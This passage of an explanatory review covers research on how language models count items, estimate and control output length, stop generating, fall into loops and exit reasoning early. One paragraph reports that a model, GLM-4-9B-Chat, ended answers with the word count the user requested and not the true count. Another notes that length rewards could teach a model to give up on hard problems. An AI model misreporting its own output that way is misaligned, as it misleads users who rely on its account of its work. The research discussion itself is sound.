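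Missing landmarks also don't fully explain the limits. Claude Sonnet 5 could copy 448 identical items exactly, five times as many as it could count. If it numbered each item while copying, it should in principle be able to count just as far, but Dai and Fan don't report testing an instruction to do this.

Splitting the list may also help. If a model counts reliably up to 30, a user can divide 100 items into four marked groups of 25 and have the model add the subtotals. Shan and colleagues cite a second study by Hasani's group on how models combine partial counts when the input is already divided this way.

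A model has a harder task when it must divide a row of identical symbols itself, because it has to count to place each boundary. In 95 of the wrong traces, the model got the full groups right but the size of the last, incomplete group wrong. Subtotals can still help. The two gpt-oss models keep subtotals in their reasoning, and that reasoning increased their capacity by 64 and 113 per cent.

### Counting objects in images

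Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, tend to count small numbers of objects exactly and larger numbers approximately. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures of up to 10 black dots. It gave the exact number for 76 per cent of the pictures and came within one for 96 per cent. The model's activations for one to four dots form separate clusters, while those for larger numbers increasingly overlap. Che and colleagues compare this to how people recognize small numbers at a glance and estimate larger ones.

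They traced the circuit by patching activations between pictures that differed only in the number of dots. Up to about layer 15, the answer depended on the activations at the image's tokens. The count then moved to the last token of the prompt, where patching had its greatest effect at layer 23. Of the model's 784 attention heads, 43 clearly influenced the answer. Early heads pick out colours and shapes, middle ones turn this visual information into number concepts, and late ones help produce the answer.

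Che and colleagues then trained the model on 8,000 simple synthetic pictures. Its accuracy on other counting benchmarks rose by an average of 8.36 per cent, so what it learned from dots and polygons carried over to more realistic images.

*Give the Model a Finger* (2026) found that exact counting reached 6 for Qwen3-VL-8B and about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The study also had models place a tag on each object, which is the visual equivalent of writing a list. Qwen3-VL-8B's total matched its number of tags 95 per cent of the time, but for every 100 objects, it left about 47 untagged and placed about 45 tags that matched no object. As with the faulty copies of identical letters, the model lost track of the input while still keeping track of its output.

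### Do these limits show that models only imitate counting?

In the first version of their study, Dai and Fan drew a much broader conclusion from these measurements. They argued that models count by using up a finite set of internal states, like fingers, rather than by applying a general rule of adding one for each item. In their view, models only appear to follow such a rule until the states run out. The best evidence for this view is that capacity depends on the symbols in the string, since a general rule should work as well with section signs as with commas.

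A limit is much weaker evidence, because a system that applies a rule imprecisely can also have one. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained applied its rule imprecisely and failed on long strings. Answers that are exactly 100 too low also suggest a flawed procedure more than an exhausted set of states. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly updated a running total 320 times, so at least one model can apply a simple arithmetic rule far beyond its counting capacity.

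Dai and Fan also argued that counting competes with reasoning and coding for a single limited resource, because GPT-5.4 mini counted less accurately when it also had to do these tasks. When they repeated such tests on two other models for the revised paper, most of the added tasks lowered counting capacity no more than unrelated text of similar length did. The clearest exception was following a chain of links, which reduced Claude Sonnet 5's capacity by a third.

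In the revised paper, Dai and Fan drop the claim that models merely mimic rules. They now propose that counting measures an ability to keep track of a whole task, and they hypothesize that this ability matters for long tasks. In support, they report that counting capacity correlates with the length of the tasks a model can complete, as measured by the research organization METR (0.74 across 24 models, after allowing for general ability). But between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, that length rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed at around 600 items.

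## Can a language model keep to a requested length?

Most of the tests so far gave a model a finished string to count. A model that has to write 200 words must keep count of a text it is still producing. It has to estimate how long the text is so far, plan how much to say, and adjust when the text departs from the plan. For example, a 200-word summary of four points allows about 50 words for each. If the first two points take 130 words, the model has to detect this and cover the other two in 35 words each. Breaking lines at a fixed width is easier, because a sentence that doesn't fit on one line can continue on the next.

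### How closely models follow length instructions

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, gave 26 models a total of 10,800 different requests for answers, summaries, arguments and creative writing. Each request asked for a text equal to, at most or at least a certain length. The ten lengths doubled from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese). For "equal to" requests, the score depends on the relative deviation

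D = (actual length − requested length) / requested length.

A text that is too short scores 100·e^(5D), and one that is too long scores 100·e^(−2D), where D is the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. For a 100-word request, a text of 90 words scores 61 and a text of 110 words scores 82.

On "equal to" requests, 23 of the models averaged below 60, about the score a text gets for being 10 per cent too short or 26 per cent too long. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 75.4. Nineteen models scored above 90 on "at most" requests, but a model can meet an upper limit without counting by writing little. Only six scored above 90 on "at least" requests.

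Models did worst on long texts, and none consistently scored more than 40 when asked for 4,096 words or more. Some of these failures have little to do with counting. When asked for 8,192 words, models on average refused, stopped early or took a similar shortcut more than 10 per cent of the time. The researchers also asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or roughly its maximum output if that was lower. Only seven models reached the requested length even in the longest tenth of their outputs.

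All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) has since trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to score higher than o3-mini. Its score on the same benchmark rose from 53.8 to 80.6, although the paper left out the two longest targets.

How well a model keeps to a requested length also depends on how the user phrases the request. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares six wordings of the same word-count requirement on thirteen models. A negative wording made models less likely to hit an exact count, but had no clear effect when the request allowed 8 to 12 words. The test counts every string between spaces as a word, including those in headings and introductory phrases, so a model can fail with an answer of exactly the right length because it began with "Here is the answer".

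### Estimating the length of a text

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarize government reports in 100 to 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked how long it was. The average error grew with the length of the text, whether they asked for the length in tokens, words or sentences.

Llama-3.1-8B estimated word counts much more accurately than token counts, and it also kept to word limits more closely. On average, it missed word targets by 33 words and token targets by 109 tokens.

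This is only a correlation across three models, but an experiment by Zhang, Du and colleagues tests whether better estimation causes better compliance. They trained four models to count the words in a text, without rewarding them for keeping to a limit. LIFEBench scores barely changed, from 46.0 to 46.8 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers then rewarded these models for hitting requested lengths, and they scored 3.9 points higher on average than models trained only with the rewards. Better estimation therefore seems to help only once a model has learned to use it.

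A model can also state the requested length of its answer instead of the actual length. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models to end their answers with a word count. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the number the user had requested even when its answer was far longer or shorter.

Information inside the network about how much the model has written can be much more precise. In 2016, Xing Shi, Kevin Knight and Deniz Yuret found that LSTM translation models use a group of hidden units to produce sentences of the right length. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in transformers that shorten single sentences, in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*. A small neural network could predict how many tokens the model had written from the output of the second layer's attention, with an R² of 0.95 or more in most models.

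Any transformer has information about position, so this result alone is weak evidence of length control. Moon and colleagues therefore multiplied the ten units most closely related to length by various factors. In one example, Llama-2-13B normally shortened a 22-word sentence to 7 words. Multiplying the units by 10 gave 6 words, and multiplying them by −10 gave 19. Multiplying the ten units least related to length had no effect. The length-related units can therefore influence length, but such extreme factors don't show how much the model normally relies on them. The method failed in models with grouped-query attention, a more efficient design in which several heads share keys and values, until the researchers fine-tuned them.

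### Does the network plan the length of a reply?

Other probes predict the total length of a reply before the model has written any of it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks to do this from a model's activations at the prompt. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths, including on a second set of prompts not used in training.

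Dong and colleagues define planning so that any successful prediction of this kind counts as a plan. But a probe could predict length well by recognizing the kind of question, even if the model doesn't represent a target length. For example, a question about why oceans matter usually gets a longer answer than one about the capital of France.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how much of the prediction such cues can explain. They tested several predictors on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to school mathematics problems:

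| Predictor of the solution's length | Average error (tokens) |
|---|---|
| The same typical length for every problem | 58.7 |
| The prompt's length and vocabulary | 50.5 |
| A linear probe at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |

The prompt's length and vocabulary thus account for half of the probe's advantage over a constant guess. The other half could still come from the prompt, since the probe may be detecting how many steps a problem needs. No predictor that uses only the prompt can be perfect, because the length of the model's solution varies between attempts at the same problem. This variation alone leads to an average error of about 35 tokens.

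A second probe estimated the remaining length at every token of the solution. Its average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for a method that took the first probe's estimate and subtracted one for each token written. The activations therefore gain information about length as the solution develops. This information need not come from a plan either, because the text itself shows progress. For example, a solution that has reached its final sum is nearly finished.

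The most suggestive result is that the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. At comparable positions without this word, the estimate fell by 0.7 tokens. The model may have updated an internal representation of how much work remained, but Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe could simply be responding to the word itself.

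They also steered the model along the probe's direction, which shortened the average solution from 227 tokens to 155 or lengthened it to 283, depending on the sign and strength. They did not try random directions for comparison or check whether the answers were still correct. They have not shown that the model uses this estimate, so they avoid the word "plan".

The evidence so far supports a correlation, and part of it clearly comes from the kind of prompt. A better test would swap activations between a short and a long reply to the same prompt. If reply length followed the swapped activations, the kind of prompt could not explain the result.

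When asked directly how long their answers will be, models make poor use of whatever their activations contain. Dong and colleagues told models to estimate the length of their answer before writing it. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the lengths of their replies, and most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. The probes did far better than either kind of model.

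### Adjusting when the count is correct

Xiao and colleagues also developed a method in which a program does the counting, so the model only has to plan and adjust. The prompt states the target and explains that notes about length will appear in the text. Whenever the model finishes a sentence, the program pauses it, counts the text so far and inserts a note with the total. The model then continues with the note in its context.

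Suppose the target is 100 tokens and the first sentence has 34. The program inserts "used_tokens=34". The second sentence has 29 tokens, so the next note gives 63. A third sentence of 21 tokens brings the total to 84, leaving 16. If the model writes a closing sentence of 14 tokens, it finishes at 98. The program supplies only the current count, so the model still has to compare it with the target and choose a sentence that fits.

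For Qwen3-8B, the notes reduced the average error on report summaries from 52 to 23 tokens. When the target was a number of sentences, the share of summaries that hit it exactly rose from 36 to 79 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-4B came within 10 tokens of the target more often with the notes, but its average error rose from 58 to 61 tokens. Since the model had the correct count, these errors must come from how it used that count. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut Qwen3-4B's average error to 26 tokens.

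The notes can also make answers worse by focusing the model on the length target. On general questions with token targets, they lowered the quality of Qwen3-8B's answers, as scored by another model, from 7.8 to 6.8. After the model was fine-tuned on texts that contained such notes, its answers scored 8.0 and missed the target by an average of 16 tokens, compared with 60 for the original model.

### Where to keep the count

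Researchers have tried to improve length control by keeping the count in different places. Early work on translation built it into the network's input. Lakew, Di Gangi and Federico (2019), in *Controlling the Output Length of Neural Machine Translation*, added length information to the transformer's position encoding, aiming for translations that fit subtitles and dubbed speech.

*Machine Translation with Unsupervised Length-Constraints* (2020) compares several ways to control the length of translations from German to English, measured in word pieces rather than whole words. When the target was half the length of the source text, a model without length information missed it by about 10 word pieces on average. Stating the target in the source text reduced the error to about 1.5. Errors nearly disappeared when the part of the network that writes the translation received the length through its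 embeddings or position encoding. The network has to learn to use this input in training, so users cannot add it to a finished model.

Training rewards leave the counting to the network itself. Zhang, Du and colleagues gave a text of length L, written for a target c, the reward

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c).

With a target of 100 words, texts of 80 and 120 words both get a reward of 0.8. The model writes four texts for each request, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training with these rewards alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's LIFEBench score from 53.8 to 70.9. Also training the model to count the words in its own texts raised the score to 80.6.

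The user doesn't need markers or extra software with this method, but the training can damage other abilities. According to the paper, the largest loss on three general benchmarks was 2.02 points, but in its own results Llama-3.1-8B fell 8 points on school mathematics, from 82.5 to 74.5.

A model can keep count by writing a countdown into its text. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) told models to write, before each word, the number of words left. A four-word sentence reads "4 Rain 3 fell 2 all 1 night 0", and software removes the numbers afterwards. The model only has to subtract one from the last number it wrote. When GPT-4.1 had to write texts of 1 to 1,000 words, the countdown raised the share with exactly the right length from 1.9 to 94.2 per cent.

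The countdown shows a model how much length remains but doesn't supply the content to fill it. The prompt warns against the typical error of running out of material and filling the remaining space with bare numbers. On more varied tasks, GPT-4.1's exact matches rose from 9.7 to 74.9 per cent according to the paper's table (the text gives 96.3), while the quality of its answers fell from 4.8 to 4.1. When the model first wrote a free draft and then rewrote it with the countdown, quality rose to 5.3 but exact matches fell to 66.9 per cent, so planning the content separately seems to improve quality. Some models also handle the format badly. For instance, o4-mini sometimes refused or broke off after a few markers, so its average error rose even though it hit the exact length more often.

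An outside program can keep an exact count, as in the method with inserted notes, or it can estimate how much text is still to come. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a separate network to make such an estimate at every token. If r tokens remain, the network should output

V = −(1 − γʳ),

where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, V is about −0.10 when 10 tokens remain and −0.63 when 100 remain. V always stays between −1 and 0, which makes training easier when some texts have a few tokens and others more than 30,000.

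To shorten an answer, the software raises the probability of tokens after which the estimator predicts less remaining text. The model can then finish its answer in fewer tokens, whereas a hard cap cuts the text off wherever it is. On school mathematics problems with about 200 tokens per solution, Zhang, Yang and colleagues got 63 per cent of answers correct with their method and 6 per cent with a cap. Running the extra network alongside the language model slows generation.

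## What makes a language model stop writing or stop reasoning?

Even with an accurate count and a good plan for its reply, a model must still produce the end token to stop. At each step, it divides probability between this token and all the others in its vocabulary. The end token's probability at each step and the software's rule for picking tokens determine how long the output will be.

### From stop probabilities to lengths

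Let N be the step at which the end token appears, and let pₜ be the stop probability at step t, averaged over the texts that the model might have written by then. An output can end at step t only if it continued at every earlier step, so

P(N = t) = (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₜ₋₁) · pₜ.

Suppose the stop probability is 1 per cent at every step. The chance that the output is still running after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. Summing this over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives a mean length of 1/0.01, or 100 tokens including the end token. The chance of passing 300 tokens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Half of the outputs end by step 69, and only about 8 per cent end between steps 90 and 110. A model that has to write about 100 tokens therefore needs a stop probability that stays near zero for most of the text and rises steeply close to the target.

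In real models, the stop probability varies from token to token. If every sentence has 20 tokens, a model might stop only at the end of a sentence, with a probability of 20 per cent each time. The mean length is again about 100 tokens, and about 3.5 per cent of texts pass 300. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, found such a pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In passages from Wikipedia, its stop probability jumped where the text could have ended, such as after a full stop.

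Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, collected 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, in four kinds of task, from three families of models. The number of replies typically fell exponentially with length, as it would if the stop probability were roughly constant among the longer replies. But this pattern combines many prompts, and the stop probability for a single prompt may behave quite differently.

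Cheng and colleagues also prove that ordinary generation is equivalent to a two-stage choice, in which the model first stops or continues and, if it continues, picks a word. Suppose the end token has a probability of 20 per cent, "and" has 60 per cent and "because" has 20 per cent. This is the same as stopping with a probability of 20 per cent and otherwise writing "and" three times out of four. The equivalence concerns only the probabilities, and the same model could equally be described as first choosing whether to write "and". The proof is therefore no evidence that networks contain a separate mechanism for stopping.

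### Why some outputs never end

These formulas assume that the software draws each token at random from the model's full distribution, but most decoding rules restrict the choice. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the most probable ones. If the stop probability is 1 per cent at every step and some other token is always more probable, sampling from the full distribution stops after 100 tokens on average, while greedy decoding never stops.

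Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that sampling from the full set of tokens always ends if the network's internal values stay within fixed bounds, as they do in most designs. Under this condition, the stop probability never falls below some positive number ξ, so the chance of continuing past t steps is at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Welleck and colleagues also constructed a network in which the end token always ranks last. Any rule that excludes even just the lowest-ranked token at each step will run forever on this network.

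Trained networks are less extreme, but many of their texts still fail to end. Welleck and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on Wikipedia and had them continue sentences for up to 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. Every text ended under full sampling, but under greedy decoding 12.4 per cent of texts from a plain recurrent network and 1.5 per cent from an LSTM had not ended by the limit. For GPT-2, 37.9 per cent of greedy texts had not ended after 500 tokens, although some might have ended later. Unfinished texts often repeat themselves, and one of the networks wrote "The One" dozens of times in a row.

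A simple remedy for top-k and nucleus sampling is to keep the end token among the candidates whatever its rank. This does not help greedy decoding, so Welleck and colleagues also changed how the network computes the stop probability:

pₜ = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ · σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σₜ.

The network chooses the factors σ, which lie between 0 and 1, and ε is a small constant. Every step multiplies the product by a number below 1, so the stop probability can only rise. With ε = 0.0025, the value used for GPT-2, it passes 50 per cent after at most 277 steps, and from then on even greedy decoding has to pick the end token. Every text did end within the limit. But the model became worse at predicting text, as its perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing, so lower is better.)

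Choi and colleagues explain the loss with two sentences, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." After "boy", the stop probability should be high, but if the text goes on, it should drop sharply. A probability that can only rise cannot do this. Their version sets only a rising minimum:

pₜ = λₜ + (1 − λₜ) · (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ).

Here the network can choose any λₜ between 0 and 1, so the stop probability can take any value between the minimum, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, and 1. With ε = 0.00001, the modified GPT-2 predicted text as well as the ordinary version. But the minimum stop probability is then only 1 per cent after 1,000 tokens and doesn't reach 50 per cent until about 69,000, far beyond GPT-2's limit of 1,024. The share of texts generated by greedy decoding that were still unfinished after 1,000 tokens fell only from 27 to 23 per cent, which is within the variation between training runs.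 Raising ε to 0.0005 reduced the share to 7 per cent but made prediction slightly worse.

Changing the decoding rule was more effective at making texts end than changing the model. When Choi and colleagues sampled from the two most probable tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, essentially all texts from the ordinary GPT-2 ended within 1,000 tokens. Nucleus sampling with a low threshold of 0.2 hardly helped, because a single token's probability often exceeds that threshold.

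### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as models grew and companies trained them to follow instructions, but returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if it contained a 30-token sequence that appeared at least 20 times.

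Looping depended strongly on temperature, the number that divides the logits before they are converted into probabilities. A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding, and higher values make unlikely tokens more probable. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent, while QwQ-32B, the model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on hard problems (51 per cent) than on easy ones (13 per cent).

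Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning, since a perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more often than the teacher. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70 per cent of the time and restates a known fact the other 30 per cent. If the student cannot distinguish the right step from four others, training leads it to spread the 70 per cent evenly over all five, giving each 14 per cent. Restating the fact, at 30 per cent, is then the most probable action, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions, and the models did get stuck in this way.

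In one response, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating how to form a two-letter word. When QwQ-32B continued from the text just before the final loop, it made progress. A second mechanism may explain another response, in which the model repeatedly started again, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction. Once repetition begins, each copy of a passage makes another copy more probable. The end token is unlikely inside such a loop because nothing in the repeated passage marks an ending.

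Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the student models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. The added randomness helps a model leave a loop but doesn't make the right step easier to find. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) also points to difficulty as a cause, reporting that models tend to start repeating when their reasoning reaches an impasse, often just after a reflective phrase.

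Loops still affect current models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) examines models with 26 and 31 billion parameters on three prompts that often cause loops. It distinguishes loops from another kind of overrun, in which a model keeps correcting itself until it runs out of tokens but never repeats a passage word for word, so a check for repeated text would miss it. An internal intervention on the larger model, combined with a penalty on repeated tokens, eliminated exact loops in eight long test runs, but only four ended naturally, and the other four fell into looser loops.

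A model sometimes has to repeat itself, for example when it copies a list, so suppressing all repetition would do harm. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identifies features in Qwen models that help cause endless repetition, and finds that they are also active during normal repetition. Its developers therefore did not train the models to suppress them.

The developers of Jais 3, a family of six Arabic-centred models released in November 2026, chose a narrower correction. *Jais 3* (2026) describes how they found the token at which each loop began and trained the model to prefer other tokens that it had already ranked as plausible there. They applied this to all six models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. Developers evidently still consider loops common enough to need a separate training stage.

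### Why the most probable output can be empty

Software that looks for the most probable complete text, instead of choosing one token at a time, can fail in a different way by favoring texts that are too short. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every additional token lowers it. A translation of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the probability of stopping at the first step is 0.001, the empty translation is more probable than this good one.

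Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often a machine translation model gives its highest probability to an empty translation. There are too many possible translations to score them all, but a translation's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so a search can abandon a partial translation once its probability drops below that of the best complete one found so far. This let them find the model's most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. It was empty for 51.8 per cent of them, including almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

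Greedy decoding and beam search never returned an empty translation. They gave good results because they failed to find the most probable translation. Beam search that kept ten partial texts at a time missed it for 57.7 per cent of the sentences, yet scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the exact search scored 2.1. Wider beams made the translations worse because they came closer to finding the short outputs to which the model assigned the highest probability.

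Even with the empty translation excluded, the most probable translations are often too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were only a third to half as long as the source. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the length works better. In the example above, the 20-token translation then scores about −0.36 per token and the empty one about −6.9. Dividing by length corrected the lengths, but exact search still produced slightly worse translations than ordinary beam search.

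In the example, the empty translation has a probability of 0.1 per cent, so sampling would return it about once in a thousand attempts. It can still be the most probable single output because the remaining 99.9 per cent is divided among many acceptable translations.

The same arithmetic applies to current chat models, and the advantage of an empty reply grows with the length of the alternative. A 500-token reply with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻²³, so an immediate end could be the most probable output even if its chance were one in a billion. This matters little in practice, because chat software generates replies token by token and does not search for the most probable complete reply. The empty replies that Anthropic reports for Claude come from the pattern of the conversation, not from such a search.

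### How much reasoning comes after the answer

A reasoning model ends its chain of thought with a special end-of-thinking token, then ends its answer with the ordinary end token. Many models reason for too long. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) defines this overthinking by its effect on performance, which improves with longer reasoning up to a point and then declines.

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), researchers asked five models for a trial answer at each step of their reasoning on five benchmarks. Between 41 and 52 per cent of the reasoning tokens came after the first step at which the trial answer matched the final one.

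This percentage overstates how much reasoning a model could skip. The first answer that matches the final one may be a lucky guess, particularly on multiple-choice questions, and it counts as a match even when both are wrong. The measure also depends on hindsight, because when a model first reaches an answer, it isn't yet clear whether further checking will change it.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether six open models carry a signal, available when they reach an answer, that the answer is right. They split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece contained one intermediate answer, and had another language model judge whether that answer was correct. They then trained probes to predict this judgement from the reasoning model's activations at the end of each piece.

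The probes worked well on mathematics, with an AUC above 0.9 for the best combination of model and benchmark. Their confidence was also fairly accurate, so that about 80 per cent of the answers they rated as 80 per cent likely to be correct were correct. Stopping the reasoning as soon as a probe was confident enough reduced token use by up to 24 per cent without lowering accuracy. This is about half the share of tokens that *Stop When Reasoning Converges* classifies as redundant, though the two studies used different methods.

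Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but do not use this information efficiently. The evidence that they encode correctness has limits. A probe trained on one set of school mathematics problems transferred well to another, but on logic puzzles its AUC fell to 0.56, little better than guessing. Long before the model had written an answer, probes could also predict to some extent whether it would be correct. Both results could arise if the probes partly detect how hard a problem is. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would remove that cue. As with the count probes, testing whether the signal affects when the model stops would also require an intervention.

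### Other signals for an early exit

Other methods end the reasoning early using different signals. DynaSoR prompts the model for a trial answer at regular intervals and stops once the answers agree. DEER prompts for one whenever the model writes "Wait", and stops if the model assigns the answer a high enough probability. *SpecExit* (2025) points out that these prompts require extra computation and that their effect depends on the task. The words "Final Answer is" get the model to answer a mathematics problem, but in programming tasks the model generates extra text. SpecExit therefore trains a small network to estimate the progress of the reasoning from the model's activations.

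*TERMINATOR* (2026) also uses the activations, but to detect where the model's final answer first appears, whether or not that answer is correct. Its detector therefore doesn't need the correct answer while the model is running. It can save tokens when the model is going to be wrong anyway, but it can't detect when more reasoning might have changed the answer.

Another option is to have the model assess whether its own reasoning is sufficient. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) takes this approach, but also cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially about wrong answers, and become more overconfident the longer they reason. A rule that stops at high confidence may therefore end the reasoning when the model has become confident in a wrong answer.

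### What happens when software ends the thinking

DEER and DynaSoR can insert the end-of-thinking token to end the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models often continue to reason anyway. After the inserted token, a model may write more self-corrections, arrive at an answer and produce a second end-of-thinking token before writing its reply. The table gives the share of responses with this second token, averaged over five benchmarks.

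| Model | With DEER (%) | With DynaSoR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

The two models with 14 billion parameters behave very differently, so size alone does not explain the differences. The timing of the exit matters more. When R1-Distill-14B ended its own thinking on mathematics problems, a second token never appeared. When the software cut off more than 90 per cent of the reasoning, one appeared in about 40 per cent of responses. The more reasoning the early exit removed, the longer the continued reasoning tended to be (correlation 0.67), so the model seems to resume roughly where it left off.

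Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens pay too little attention to the inserted token. They added a constant to that token's attention score in every head, which made continued reasoning much rarer. Adding the constant to the scores of other nearby tokens did not. On the 99 mathematics problems where R1-Distill-14B had continued to reason, the share of answers with a second such token fell from 100 to 19 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 1,678 to 777 tokens.

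Accuracy on these 99 problems fell too, from 91.9 to 79.8 per cent, so some of the continued reasoning had been useful. Accuracy on the other 401 problems rose slightly, and the total number of correct answers went from 437 to 438. The stronger signal therefore saved tokens without lowering overall accuracy, but it stopped the reasoning too early on some problems.

A fixed budget of thinking tokens can also cause a model to keep reasoning after the end-of-thinking token, because the software inserts that token when the budget runs out, even if the model hasn't finished reasoning. Developers can instead train the model to finish within the budget. Koh and colleagues mention several methods that train models to reason more briefly, including a 2025 method by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck.

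Such training has to balance length against correctness. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.001 points for each token by which it misses the budget. A correct solution that runs 1,500 tokens over earns −0.5, while a wrong answer exactly on budget earns 0, so the model could learn to give up on hard problems. With a penalty of 0.0001, the correct solution earns 0.85, but the penalty only weakly discourages missing the budget. Length training can also damage other abilities, as when training Llama-3.1-8B on word targets made it worse at mathematics.

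### What the end signal represents

The stop probability is a single number that can rise because the task is complete, the text has reached a typical length, the model is confident in its answer, or an ending suits the style of the text. These conditions usually occur together in ordinary writing, so researchers can separate their effects only in closely controlled tasks.

In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small recurrent networks to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop. The networks' internal states depended on how much remained to be copied. A network with two copies left was in nearly the same state whether the instruction had asked for three copies or four. Dräger then changed the state at the boundary between two copies to the one that normally occurs with one fewer copy left. In 94.4 per cent of new sequences, the network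 stopped exactly one copy early and made no other mistake. This shows that the end signal in these networks depends on how much remains to be copied.

A second kind of recurrent network produced the same behaviour through a different mechanism. Its state consists of 64 pairs of numbers, each of which rotates at its own fixed rate, like the hand of a clock. The pairs' contributions to the end token cancel out while the network is copying and line up when it should stop. When Dräger rotated each pair by a different angle, the network stopped at the intended time in less than 5 per cent of cases, although it still copied almost every symbol correctly.

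These networks received an explicit count and little other information. When training offers other cues, a network may rely on those. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) compared networks trained with and without end tokens. They wanted to know whether learning when to stop affects what a network writes, so in testing they blocked the end token and chose the stopping point themselves.

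On nested brackets, LSTMs trained with and without end tokens were both perfect at the lengths they had trained on. On sequences about ten times longer, with up to six levels of nesting, those trained with end tokens scored 68 per cent at closing brackets, compared with 98 per cent for those trained without. The internal states of the LSTMs trained with end tokens were spread out by position in the sequence, even though position doesn't affect which bracket comes next. Beyond the trained lengths, these states clustered at the end of the range seen in training or fell outside it.

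Newman and colleagues found a different problem in SCAN, a task in which networks turn commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions. After training on lists of up to 22 actions, LSTMs trained with end tokens got 18 per cent of the longer lists right, and those trained without them got 61 per cent. In the LSTMs trained with end tokens, once the end token became the most probable one, the internal state stayed where it was, and the network repeated its last action or wrote unrelated ones. Transformers showed a smaller difference at that cutoff, with 53 per cent right with end tokens and 58 per cent without. In translation from German to English, leaving out the end tokens had no consistent effect, possibly because real sentences contain many other signs that they are about to finish.

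Position was an unusually good cue in the bracket experiment because all the training sequences were long, so an end token never followed a short one. The result is therefore more a warning about training data than a general law. Training data can also teach other shortcuts. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a diffusion language model filled entire blocks with end tokens because these often appeared next to each other in its training data.

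Fine-tuning also changes typical reply length. Cheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally write longer replies than their base models, which often treated story prompts as short texts to complete. The same words can therefore lead to very different stop probabilities, depending on what kind of text the model has learned to produce.

Networks can also represent that a sequence is complete without having learned to stop. Newman and colleagues trained a simple probe to detect the points where every bracket is closed and the sequence could end. On very long sequences with brackets nested up to six levels deep, the probe was 100 per cent accurate in networks trained without end tokens and 95 per cent accurate in those trained with them.

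## Why do diffusion models get numbers and lengths wrong?

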